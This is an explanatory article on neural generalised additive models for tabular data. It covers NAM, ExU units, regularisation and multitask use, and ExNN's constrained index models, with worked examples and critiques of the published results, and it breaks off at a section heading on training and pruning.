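# Neural generalised additive models: how NAM, ExNN and GAMI-Net work, what they cost, and where they fall short

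## What is a generalised additive model, and why build one from neural networks?

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate curves, one for each input. A model of hospital mortality might have a curve for age, a curve for blood pressure and a curve for heart rate. The prediction for a patient is the sum of a constant and the height of each curve at that patient's values. Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s. Neural GAMs also add up curves, but use a small neural network to produce each one. The best-known early designs, NAM, ExNN and GAMI-Net, appeared around 2020 and 2021. ExNN and GAMI-Net loosen the rule of one curve per input.

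These models are mostly used on tabular data, where each row is a case (a patient, a loan application) and each column is a feature (age, income). Choosing a model for such data has often looked like a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe this trade-off in medicine: boosted trees, random forests and neural networks tend to be more accurate, but people usually cannot understand how they reach their predictions, while logistic regression and single decision trees are intelligible but often much less accurate.

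### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

One response to the trade-off is to train the black box anyway and explain it afterwards. Two popular tools for this are LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, object that such explanations are based on a limited number of cases, so the model may still behave unexpectedly on a new one. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, add that many after-the-fact summaries reduce a complicated function to one or two dimensions, and that a simpler stand-in model may not reproduce the original accurately.

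The other response is to restrict the model itself until people can inspect its formula directly. This is called intrinsic interpretability, and GAMs are an example. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) stress that a GAM's curves describe exactly how it computes a prediction. This is true by construction, and no after-the-fact method can match it, but the guarantee is fairly narrow. The curves describe only the model, and as Agarwal and colleagues point out, they do not show what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's fever. They also don't help much if the features mean nothing to the reader. Whether people understand the curves is an empirical question.

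### The formula, and one prediction by hand

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced the general form. In current notation, for K features, it is

g(E[y]) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with feature values x1 to xK, β is a constant, and each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. If every f is a straight line, the formula reduces to linear or logistic regression. A GAM's advantage over those models is that its curves can bend. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) fitted a GAM to 1,030 concrete samples to predict strength from age and ingredients. The curve for cement was nearly straight, but the curves for water and age were not, so a linear model's slopes for water and age would have misled anyone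 who read them as the effects of those features.

Hastie and Tibshirani give a statistical reason for estimating a sum of separate curves rather than a single surface over all the features. To estimate an outcome without assuming a formula, one averages over similar cases. With many features, hardly any two cases are similar in all of them, so the average has to include cases that are not really similar. Estimating a curve over one feature only requires cases that are similar in that feature. However, a plain GAM cannot represent interactions. If a drug helps the young and harms the old, adding a curve for age to a separate term for the drug cannot reproduce the pattern.

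The function g is the link function, which connects the sum to the expected outcome. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, it can leave the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. The log-odds convert a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, to a scale that covers all numbers, as a sum of curves can. Hastie and Tibshirani mention that this scale also suits medicine because a population's baseline risk enters only as an added constant, so the curves can show what modifies that risk.

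Suppose a mortality model has an intercept of β = −2 and two features. For one patient, the age curve is +0.9 and the blood-pressure curve is −0.3, so the log-odds of death are −2 + 0.9 − 0.3 = −1.4. Inverting the link function gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. If both curves were zero, the log-odds would be −2 and the risk about 12%.

Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, not the risk scale, which is easy to forget when reading a graph. An age contribution of +0.9 always multiplies the odds by about 2.5, but it raises the risk from 12% to 25% for a patient whose log-odds were otherwise −2, and only from 88% to 95% for one whose log-odds were otherwise +2.

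The formula does not determine the curves uniquely. Adding 1 to the age curve everywhere and subtracting 1 from the blood-pressure curve everywhere leaves every prediction unchanged. The standard remedy is to require each curve to average zero over the data and let β set the overall level. Agarwal and colleagues do this by subtracting each curve's mean. Positive values on a curve then raise the prediction relative to the baseline and negative values lower it, and an analyst can delete a curve without biasing the predictions up or down. Other constraints would also remove the ambiguity, but Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, notes that this one gives the narrowest confidence intervals around the curves.

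Centring determines only the constants. Hastie and Tibshirani noted in their original paper that when features depend on each other, more than one set of curves can produce the same fitted sum. They thought this mattered less if the goal was prediction, but it matters a good deal for a model whose main appeal is its curves.

### Splines and backfitting

The classical way to represent a shape function is with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. Wood describes it as a weighted sum, f(x) = w1·b1(x) + w2·b2(x) + ..., in which the building blocks b are fixed in advance and only the weights w need estimating. Such a curve can fit the random noise in the data, so the fit includes a penalty, λ∫f″(x)²dx, which grows with the amount of bending and is zero for a straight line. Increasing λ makes the curve straighter and its fit to the data looser. Software chooses λ from the data,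 for instance by leaving out observations and checking how well the curve predicts them.

That deals with one curve. To fit several, Hastie and Tibshirani used an algorithm called backfitting, which works on one curve at a time:

1. Set β to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Fit the first curve to what remains of the outcome once β and the other curves have had their share.
3. Do the same for the second curve, and so on to the last.
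4. Return to the first curve, discard it and refit it against the current versions of the others. Keep cycling until the total error stops falling.

If a house sold for 50,000 above the average, and the current curves for income and location account for 30,000 and 5,000 of that, then the target for the building-age curve is the remaining 15,000 for this house. The target will probably shift a little on the next pass, because the other curves will have changed.

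Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra loop because log-odds can't be meaningfully subtracted from a 0 or a 1. Hastie and Tibshirani's method, local scoring, computes an artificial target for each case, equal to the current log-odds plus (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), where y is the outcome and p is the current predicted probability. It then runs backfitting on these targets, weighting each case by p(1 − p), recomputes the targets and repeats.

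Backfitting works with smoothers other than splines. The 1986 paper mostly used a simpler one that fits short straight lines to neighbouring points, and Hastie and Tibshirani expected other smoothers to do as well or better. Spline-based GAMs no longer need backfitting. Once each curve is a weighted sum of known functions, a GAM is a large linear model with penalties, and modern methods estimate all the weights together, as Wood explains.

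### Boosted trees, and pairs of features

Splines are smooth, so they round off the jumps that sometimes occur in real data, for example at a threshold where doctors begin a treatment. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke therefore tried building shape functions from decision trees, which produce steps. The best method they compared on real regression and classification tasks combined gradient boosting with very small trees, and it lowered the average loss by about 5% compared with earlier GAMs.

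This line of work led to the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is distributed in the open-source library InterpretML. Its training loop resembles backfitting. The algorithm takes the features in turn, computes what the current model leaves unexplained, and fits a small tree that may split only on the current feature. Backfitting replaces the feature's old curve with the new one, whereas boosting adds the new tree to the existing curve. According to InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a very low learning rate keeps each addition so small that the order of the features does not matter. After many rounds a feature may have thousands of trees, but each is a step function of that feature alone, so they add up to one jagged curve that can be read in place of the trees.

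The strict rotation is no longer the default. Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, training has also included some smoothing and greedy steps, which favour the features that currently reduce the error most. InterpretML's reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* says these changes can improve accuracy but may alter the curves. Two EBMs trained on the same table with different releases can therefore produce different graphs, a complaint also made about neural models.

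EBMs can also recover some of the interactions that a plain GAM misses. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding a small number of two-feature terms to the sum, and named the result a GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

The second sum runs over selected pairs only, and each of its terms can be drawn as a heatmap. Selection matters because the number of pairs grows quickly, with 20 features already making 190. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the EBM procedure first fits all the single-feature curves and takes the residuals, the part of the outcome the curves don't explain. A test called FAST then divides the plane of each pair of features into four quadrants, fits a constant in each, and measures how much that reduces the remaining error. Only the top-ranked pairs go on to the second stage, where small trees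 that split on both features of a pair model the residuals. The test takes little computation because it is so crude, but it may rank a pair too low when four constants approximate its pattern badly.

### Why neural networks?

The idea of building a GAM from neural networks predates deep learning. In 1999 William Potts proposed generalised additive neural networks, which gave each feature its own small network with a single hidden layer of typically one to five units. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the obstacle was the manual work of training them. The analyst started with one hidden unit per feature, studied a plot of the residuals for every feature, decided where to add or remove units, and retrained. This became impractical with many features, and the networks stayed small.

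Tree-based GAMs were the leading kind from 2012, and researchers returned to neural designs a few years later, using modern training methods. The explainable neural network (xNN) of 2018 applied its curves to weighted combinations of features, and ExNN added further constraints to that design. NAM went back to one network per feature. GAMI-Net added terms for selected pairs of features, as GA2Ms do.

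Boosted trees already gave accurate, readable GAMs, so the case for using neural networks had to rest on more than accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues give several reasons. A network is differentiable, so a NAM can be one component of a larger model and train together with it. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, adjusts all the curves jointly instead of in rotation. Networks are also composable, so a model that predicts several outcomes can share curves between them, which boosted-tree packages did not support at the time. Training can use GPUs and other deep-learning tools. They also observe that an accurate tree-based GAM may need millions of trees, while a NAM needs between 2 and 100 networks.

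Some of these claims look stronger than others. Differentiability is a real advantage over trees, whose step functions have no useful slope, but less clearly one over splines, which are also differentiable. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2026), in *neuralGAM*, mention an R package, deepregression, that embeds spline terms directly in a deep network, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they call NAMs the only nonlinear GAMs suited to such uses. Joint training is also optional. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo's own package fits one network per feature by backfitting, much as Hastie and Tibshirani fitted their smoothers. Comparing the number of trees with the number of networks reveals little about how much computation each model needs, because a tree with three leaves is far smaller than a network with three hidden layers. A model that runs on a GPU may also still need a lot of computation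 to train.

### Two measures of accuracy

Comparisons between these models mostly report two measures. The one for numerical outcomes is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error. It is in the same units as the outcome, and lower is better. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 have an RMSE of about 2.4, compared with a plain average of 2.

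For yes-or-no outcomes it is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks cases. The usual version, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three who survived had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The model gives the higher risk to the patient who died in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have an excellent AUC even if every risk it predicts is double the true one.

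Agarwal and colleagues use AUC for two different measures. They state that in their main classification tests it means the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scores earn roughly the share of positive cases instead of the 0.5 they would earn under the ROC curve. For their tests on criminal reoffending, they report the area under the ROC curve. The two measures are not interchangeable, especially on imbalanced data such as their card-fraud set, where only 492 of 284,807 transactions were fraudulent.

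## How does a neural additive model (NAM) learn one curve per feature?

A neural additive model (NAM) consists of one small neural network per feature. Each network takes the value of its feature, such as a patient's age, and returns a single number, which is that feature's contribution to the prediction. The model then combines the contributions as any GAM does. Because each network has only one input, plotting its output against that input shows the whole shape function. Agarwal and colleagues released the design in 2020 and published the final version in 2021.

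### Training all the curves at once

A NAM starts with random weights in all its networks. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and each training step adjusts all the networks together.

Suppose the current model predicts a 20% risk of death for a patient who died. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the error signal is the predicted probability minus the outcome, here 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Every network receives this same signal because the model adds their contributions with equal weight. The update therefore tends to raise both the age curve near this patient's age and the blood-pressure curve near this patient's blood pressure. Other patients determine which change lasts. If most patients of the same age but with different blood pressures lived, their signals push the age curve back down. This works less well when two features nearly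 always move together, because few patients then show the effect of one feature apart from the other.

Agarwal and colleagues train the NAM in batches of 1,024 cases with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. Training runs for up to 1,000 passes through the data, but ends earlier if the error on a held-out validation set stops improving. They report that when the true effect of a feature is a straight line, its network approximately recovers the line, though a plain linear term might do the same with less computation.

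Agarwal and colleagues choose between two designs for the feature networks. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's curve is made of joined straight lines. The other has a single hidden layer of 1,024 "exp-centered" (ExU) units, which they invented because their ReLU networks had trouble fitting sharp jumps.

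### The toy dataset

They demonstrated the problem on an artificial dataset with one feature. They took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for each, and generated 100 yes-or-no labels at each point with that probability. This gave 10,000 examples whose log-odds jump at random from one point to the next. The dataset has no pattern to generalise from, so it tests only whether a network can memorise the jumps. This is hard because the points are about 0.02 apart and the underlying log-odds range from about −2.2 to 2.2, so the largest possible jumps require a slope of more than 200.

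A single layer of 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. So did the three-layer network, even with the best learning rate a search could find. Both networks are large enough to represent the jagged function, so the failure lies in the training. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the cause is a known bias of neural networks towards smooth functions, which makes it hard to change a curve sharply in one place without also changing it elsewhere.

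According to a footnote in their paper, the problem does not occur with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from all the examples rather than from a random portion of them, as the usual mini-batch method does. The toy dataset is therefore evidence of a problem with ReLU units trained on mini-batches, not with ReLU networks in general. Many tabular datasets have only a few thousand rows, which makes full-batch training practical, so an analyst who suspects that a network is missing real jumps could try it before changing the units.

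### How an ExU unit makes a jump

An ordinary hidden unit with one input computes f(wx + b), where f is the activation function, such as ReLU. An ExU unit computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here b is a position on the feature's axis, and e^w is the slope of the unit's response around that position. The network stores w, the logarithm of the slope, so a small change in w can change the slope a lot. Raising w from 4 to 5 increases the slope from about 55 to about 148. ExU units make jagged functions easier to learn, but Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't expand the set of functions a network can represent.

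The activation f is a ReLU capped at a maximum value n, usually 1. With that cap, the unit outputs 0 for inputs below b, climbs to 1, and stays there. The climb has a width of e^−w, which for w = 4 is about 0.018, roughly the gap between neighbouring points in the toy dataset. Each hidden unit is in effect a step, and the output layer adds up 1,024 steps of different heights, some going up and some going down. Making one step steeper changes the curve only in the narrow range where that step climbs, whereas making an uncapped ReLU unit steeper changes the curve everywhere beyond the kink, and other units have to cancel the change.

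The starting values matter as much as the formula, because ExU networks with standard initialisation also struggled to learn jagged curves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore drew the initial values of w from a normal distribution centred between 3 and 4, which gives typical slopes of about 20 to 55. The network then begins as a random jagged curve, and training has to remove the jumps that the data do not support. A ReLU network begins smooth, so training has to add jumps instead. The ExU networks learned the toy dataset with little difficulty, but the experiment does not separate the benefit of storing the slope as a logarithm from the benefit of starting with steep slopes.

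Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, object that e^w is always positive. If b is left out, a ReLU-based ExU unit outputs zero for every negative input, and no error signal passes back through it. They propose replacing e^w with e^w − e^−w, which can take either sign. The objection seems weaker for real ExU units, which do have a b, because a value of b below the input solves the problem. The units probably just need to start with suitable values of b. The paper's comparisons are consistent with this. The replacement learned a synthetic jump at negative inputs that ExU units missed, but the two kinds of unit scored almost the same on six real datasets. The largest gap was on California house prices, with an adjusted R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.797 against 0.782.

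### The loss and the regularisers

A layer of 1,024 steep steps can fit noise as easily as signal, so a NAM with ExU units needs strong regularisation. Agarwal and colleagues minimise

L(θ) = average over cases of [ l(x, y; θ) + λ1·η(x; θ) ] + λ2·γ(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights in the model. The first term, l, measures how badly the model predicts a case. For a numerical outcome it is the squared error, (β + Σ fk(xk) − y)². For a yes-or-no outcome it is the cross-entropy, −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p), which is small when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened.

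The second term is the output penalty, η = (1/K) Σ fk(xk)², the average squared contribution of the K features. For a patient with an age contribution of +0.9 and a blood-pressure contribution of −0.3, it is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The penalty keeps a feature's curve near zero unless the curve reduces the prediction error by enough to outweigh the penalty. It also favours splitting a contribution between features that carry the same information, because squaring makes the penalty for two contributions of 0.5 half that for a single contribution of 1.

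Weight decay, γ, is a penalty on large weights, averaged over the feature networks. In an ordinary unit it pulls the slope towards zero. An ExU unit stores w but has a slope of e^w, so shrinking w towards zero pulls the slope towards e^0 = 1. That is gentle compared with a starting slope of 20 or more, but it is not flat.

The other two regularisers do not appear in the formula because they switch off parts of the model at random during training. Dropout switches off individual hidden units. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate its effect with a network for the age feature, trained on MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care patients. The versions of the network with some units switched off produced much more jagged curves than the full network, whose curve is roughly the average of theirs. Averaging tends to remove jumps that appear in only a few of these curves, but it keeps a jump that most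 of them share.

Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks during some training steps. When the age network is off, the networks for features correlated with age have to learn to predict without it. This encourages the model to spread credit over correlated features instead of concentrating it in one, which may make the model less dependent on any single feature. But the data don't settle how to divide that credit, so different dropout settings can produce different curves with similar predictions.

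How much these techniques help probably depends on the application. In *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026) adapted NAMs to delayed effects, such as deaths in the days after a heatwave. In preliminary simulations, they tried ordinary dropout, dropout of whole subnetworks, and an output penalty. None consistently improved recovery of the true functions, and they settled on weight decay as their main regulariser.

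### Which settings won, and do ExU units help?

Agarwal and colleagues tuned the regularisation strengths and the learning rate separately for each dataset, using an automated search. They list the chosen settings in the *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models*:

| Dataset | Hidden units | Output penalty (λ1) | Dropout | Feature dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores | 64, 64, 32 ReLU | 0.0205 | 0 | 0 |
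| California house prices | 64, 64, 32 ReLU | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 64, 64, 32 ReLU | 0.2078 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| MIMIC-II (intensive-care deaths) | 1,024 ExU | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credit-card fraud | 1,024 ExU | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

ExU units did better on only two of the five datasets, and feature dropout was active on only one. The fraud model needed a dropout rate of 0.8, so each training step used about a fifth of its hidden units. In the housing model, the longitude curve jumps sharply near San Francisco and Los Angeles, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that NAMs capture real structure. The settings they list for that dataset use ordinary ReLU units, so ReLU networks can evidently learn jumps of that size.

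Even where ExU units did better, the gains in accuracy were small. On MIMIC-II, both kinds of network had an AUC of about 0.829, and the ExU version's curves were jumpier. On the fraud data, ExU units raised the AUC from about 0.974 to 0.980.

Later evidence is mixed but leans against ExU units on ordinary tabular data. Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023), in *Structural Neural Additive Models*, trained NAMs with each kind of unit on four datasets, and ReLU did better on three. On California house prices, the RMSE was 0.483 with ReLU and 0.510 with ExU, a gap of more than twice the standard deviation across test folds. The two were practically tied on medical insurance costs (0.497 and 0.499), and ReLU had a slightly higher AUC on FICO data (0.799 against 0.790). ExU did better only on card fraud (0.913 against 0.904). That difference is within the variation between folds, although it is in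 the same direction as Agarwal and colleagues' own result on fraud.

The ability to fit sharp jumps can also lead a NAM to fit noise. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) generated noisy data from known curves and fitted a NAM with ExU units. The NAM's curves jumped about with the noise, fitted the true functions poorly, and showed an effect for a feature that had none. The review *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites this work to support the view that standard ReLU units perform better in practice.

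Neural curves are often too smooth, and *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) offers a different remedy. It cuts each feature into bins and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each bin. Learning neighbouring bins independently would make the curves too jagged, so DNAMite blends each bin's embedding with those of its neighbours. A single setting controls how far the blending reaches and so how smooth the curve is. In the paper's tests on synthetic survival data with known true curves, this recovered jagged shapes much better than ExU units did.

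The best and most recent evidence for ExU units comes from Helmersson and colleagues, who simulated data from four known response functions and removed one component of their model at a time, with 50 repetitions for each function. Replacing the ExU input layer with an ordinary linear one increased the error more than any other change, on all four functions. They train on the full batch by default, so the advantage probably does not come only from fixing the mini-batch problem in the toy dataset. However, they use ExU units in a different setup, with a smooth activation function instead of the capped ReLU, several subnetworks in each curve, and every ExU input scaled to between 0 and 1, the range from which they draw the initial positions b. This scaling also addresses Kim and colleagues' worry about badly placed units. A linear layer may be at a disadvantage in a model designed around ExU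 units, and the simulated functions were surfaces over exposure and time, not single-feature curves.

ReLU units look like the better default for ordinary tabular data. ExU units are worth testing on validation data when there is reason to expect abrupt jumps.

### From trained networks to a page of graphs

The trained curves still need centring before plotting. Bouchiat and colleagues explain that the networks' outputs can shift up or down during training as long as their sum has the right overall level. One convention is to make each curve average zero. Helmersson and colleagues instead use a convention common in epidemiology, in which every curve passes through zero at a chosen reference value, such as a particular temperature. The heights on the graph then show differences from that reference, and the constant describes a case in which every feature is at its reference value. Neither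 convention changes the shape of any curve.

To draw a curve, the analyst feeds a range of feature values through the network and plots the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues do this for an ensemble of NAMs, trained from different random starts and on different random splits of the data, and draw each member's curve as a thin, semi-transparent blue line. The lines merge into a dark band where the curves are similar and fan out where they differ. Pink bars behind the lines show how much data there is at each value, with darker bars for more data. The bars are needed because a network returns an output for every input, including values with hardly any training cases. In the MIMIC-II graphs, the lines varied much more in these sparse regions.

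Agreement between the lines is weaker evidence than it appears. Bouchiat and colleagues found that ReLU networks in an ensemble tend to learn nearly the same function, so a narrow band may reflect biases the networks share as much as the strength of the data. ExU units partly restored the ensemble's diversity, which is a reason to use them apart from accuracy. The spread of the lines is also not a confidence interval. Helmersson and colleagues build intervals by combining the disagreement between networks with a separate estimate of the uncertainty in each network's final layer, and even these usually contained the true value less often than their nominal 95%.

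The graphs of a single NAM describe the model exactly, as they do for any GAM. Each trained feature network works as a lookup table, so one could discard the networks and compute the model's predictions from the graphs alone, up to the precision of the drawing.

An ensemble's averaged curves describe its predictions exactly if it averages the members' sums on the log-odds scale, as Helmersson and colleagues' model does on its link scale. The average of the sums then equals the sum of the average curves, so the ensemble is itself a NAM with one curve per feature. If the ensemble averages the members' probabilities instead, the averaged curves only approximate its predictions, because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear.

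Luber and colleagues accept that a NAM's curves represent its decisions exactly, but object that each curve comes from a subnetwork whose many weights mean nothing individually. In a spline, each weight scales a known piece of the curve, so statisticians can use the weights to derive confidence bands or test whether a feature has any effect. A NAM's graph provides neither, so estimating how certain a bump in a curve is requires extra methods like those that Bouchiat and Helmersson add.

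### Sharing curves between tasks

Agarwal and colleagues also build a NAM that predicts several outcomes, or tasks, at once. Each feature gets several subnetworks instead of one. The curve for a given feature and task is a weighted sum of that feature's subnetworks, and the model learns separate weights for each task. Tasks that depend on a feature in the same way can therefore share a subnetwork. The reader still sees only one curve per feature for each task.

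The researchers tested the idea on six synthetic tasks, each with three features. All six used the same functions of the first two features, a logarithmic curve and a sharp dip. They differed only in the effect of the third feature, which the researchers built from two waves, sin(10x) and cos(15x), by adding, subtracting or combining them. Two subnetworks per feature would have been enough, but the researchers used six because nobody would know this in advance with real data. They trained on 2,500 examples, tested on 10,000 and repeated the experiment 20 times.

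The mean squared error, averaged over the tasks, fell 34%, from 1.083 for separate NAMs to 0.712 for the multitask NAM, which won 119 of the 120 comparisons. The percentage understates the improvement, because Agarwal and colleagues added random noise to the outcomes and no model could have reached zero error. If their figure of 5/6 is the noise's standard deviation, as the results imply, the noise alone adds about 0.694 to the error. The separate NAMs were then about 0.39 above this minimum, and the multitask NAM only about 0.02 above it.

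As a control, Agarwal and colleagues gave the single-task models extra subnetworks too. This sometimes helped marginally, but those models still did worse than the multitask model, which suggests that the gain came from pooling the data of six tasks and not from a bigger model. The experiment was close to a best case for multitask learning, though, because the tasks were designed to share most of their structure and data were scarce. When they treated men and women as separate tasks in the COMPAS data, the overall AUC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739, well within the variation between folds.

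The same flexibility is useful when a model must predict several numbers for a single outcome. Van Ness and colleagues predict a patient's chance of having died by each of several dates, so every feature has to contribute a value for every date. They consider splines and trees less prone to oversmoothing, but chose neural networks because the other two cannot easily produce several outputs from one curve.

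### A NAM inside a larger model

Because a NAM is differentiable, it can also supply the parameters of another model. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with records of more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients, using them to estimate how much each patient would benefit from each treatment. A NAM cannot train on these benefits directly, because the records include which drugs a patient received and whether the patient survived, but not what would have happened had the treatment been different.

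They had the NAM generate the parameters of a personalised model of mortality risk. In a simple version of such a model, the log-odds of death would be

a + θ1(x)·t1 + θ2(x)·t2 + ...

where each t is 1 if the patient received that treatment and 0 if not, and each θ(x) is the treatment's effect for a patient with features x. The NAM produces the θ values as sums of curves. Training compares the predicted risk with the patient's actual survival and passes the error back through the risk model into the NAM, so the NAM learns treatment effects without ever seeing one. In this version only patients who received a drug provide any signal about its effect, since the drug's term is zero for everyone else.

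The resulting curves show how a treatment's estimated benefit varies with a patient's characteristics, such as the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two kinds of white blood cell), which rises with inflammation. As this ratio increased, the estimated benefits of anticoagulants and of anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen fell, while the estimated benefit of glucocorticoids, a class of steroids, rose slightly. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes medical sense because steroids act more strongly against inflammation.

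The example shows that the method can be trained and its output can be read, but it is weak evidence about the drugs. Doctors decide who receives a treatment partly based on how ill the patient looks. If they gave steroids mainly to patients they thought could still recover, the curve would show a benefit even if the drug did nothing. The graphs show exactly how a NAM computes a treatment effect, but that effect can still be wrong.

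## How does ExNN work, and can its curves still be read feature by feature?

The enhanced explainable neural network (ExNN) can express interactions between features, which a NAM, like any plain GAM, misses. It can do this because each of its curves is a function of a weighted combination of features, but a curve may therefore not show the effect of any single feature.

### Curves over mixes of features

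ExNN belongs to a family called additive index models. With k curves, the formula is

g(E[y]) = μ + h1(w1·x) + h2(w2·x) + ... + hk(wk·x)

Here μ is a constant, x is the list of a case's feature values, and each w is a list of weights, one per feature. The expression w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is called a projection, and h is a curve over it. Suppose w1 has a weight of 0.6 on age, 0.8 on blood pressure and zero on everything else, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. A patient who is one standard deviation above average on both has a projection of 1.4, and h1 contributes its height at 1.4. If every w has only one non-zero weight, each projection depends on a single feature and the model is a GAM.

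The simplest interaction is a product, x1·x2. Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, point out that a NAM cannot approximate even this. An index model can represent it exactly with two curves. Let z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 and z2 = (x1 − x2)/√2. Then

x1·x2 = ½(z1² − z2²)

If x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, then z1² = 12.5 and z2² = 0.5, and half their difference is 6, the product of x1 and x2. Both curves are parabolas, one opening upwards and one downwards. But their contributions here are +6.25 and −0.25, and neither is the contribution of x1 or of x2.

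With enough curves, an index model can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, but it may need a very large number of them. Phan and colleagues show that for N features and a function with s continuous derivatives, the error shrinks at least as fast as M^(−s/(N−1)), where M is the number of curves, and that no better rate is possible in general. With ten features and two derivatives, halving the error can take about 23 times as many curves.

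Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle introduced these models in 1981 as projection pursuit regression. Peng, Zhu and Xie (2026) explain in *Efficient First-Order Methods for Estimating Generalized Additive Index Models* that the classical fitting algorithm is slow because it adds one term at a time and, for each term, alternates between improving the weights and refitting the curve. Errors in one term carry over to the others, so the algorithm often needs backfitting as well.

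### The xNN and its three faults

Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, avoided this procedure by writing the index model as a neural network, the xNN. A projection layer computes the weighted mixes. Each mix feeds its own small subnetwork, which has one input and one output and learns the curve. A combination layer multiplies each curve by a scale and adds up the results. Backpropagation trains all three parts together. Penalties on the absolute size of the projection weights and of the scales push unneeded ones towards zero.

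In an early test, the outcome was the sum of a linear function of x1, a quadratic function of x2 and a cubic function of x3, and two other features were irrelevant. An xNN with five subnetworks fitted a GAM, although it was not required to. It learned each function in a separate subnetwork with a single feature as input, and the penalties switched off the other two subnetworks.

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, found three faults in this design. First, the scales are not identifiable, because doubling a curve and halving its scale leaves every prediction unchanged. A penalty on the scales can therefore shrink them without simplifying the model. Vaughan and colleagues had acknowledged this ambiguity but kept the scales because they help to select the number of curves. Second, the projections can be correlated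 or even identical, which makes the components hard to tell apart. Third, nothing keeps the curves smooth. Yang and colleagues add that statisticians usually regard index models as uninterpretable, and argue that such a model becomes explainable only under further constraints.

### ExNN's constraints

ExNN keeps the xNN's layout. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = μ + β1·h1(w1·x) + ... + βk·hk(wk·x)

where β is the scale of a curve. Each curve must average zero over the data and have a mean square of one. This settles the ambiguity between curve and scale, because all curves now have the same typical height and β alone measures how much a curve matters. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of β then favours models with few curves.

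The projections must be orthogonal so that two curves don't cover nearly the same mix and share one effect between them. The condition is WᵀW = I, where W is the matrix with the lists w1 to wk as its columns. The squared weights in each list then add up to 1, and any two lists are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching weights add up to zero. The two mixes in the product example satisfy this condition.

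At most p directions can be at right angles to each other in a space with p features, so this constraint limits ExNN to p curves, and the guarantee that it can approximate any function no longer applies. An ExNN with p curves is in effect a GAM on rotated axes. Some rotation makes any weighted sum of squares and pairwise products of features additive, but no rotation does this for x1²·x2.

Projections with orthogonal weights can still be correlated. If each projection is a different feature, for example, the weights are orthogonal, but the inputs to the curves are as correlated as the features themselves. The constraint prevents duplicate mixes, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit between correlated features.

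ExNN penalises the sum of the absolute weights in each projection, which favours mixes of few features. Since the squared weights in each projection add up to 1, this sum is 1 for a single feature, about 1.41 for an even mix of two and about 3.16 for an even mix of ten. Limiting the sum to 1 would force every projection onto one feature and turn ExNN into a GAM. Because ExNN uses an adjustable penalty instead, it can still mix features when doing so improves the fit enough.

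The last constraint is a roughness penalty, the average of h″(z)² over the data, similar to the bending penalty on a spline. Automatic differentiation supplies the second derivatives. The recommended subnetworks have two hidden layers of 10 and 6 units with a smooth activation function, tanh. The penalty would have no effect on a ReLU network, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks.

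### Training, pruning and refitting

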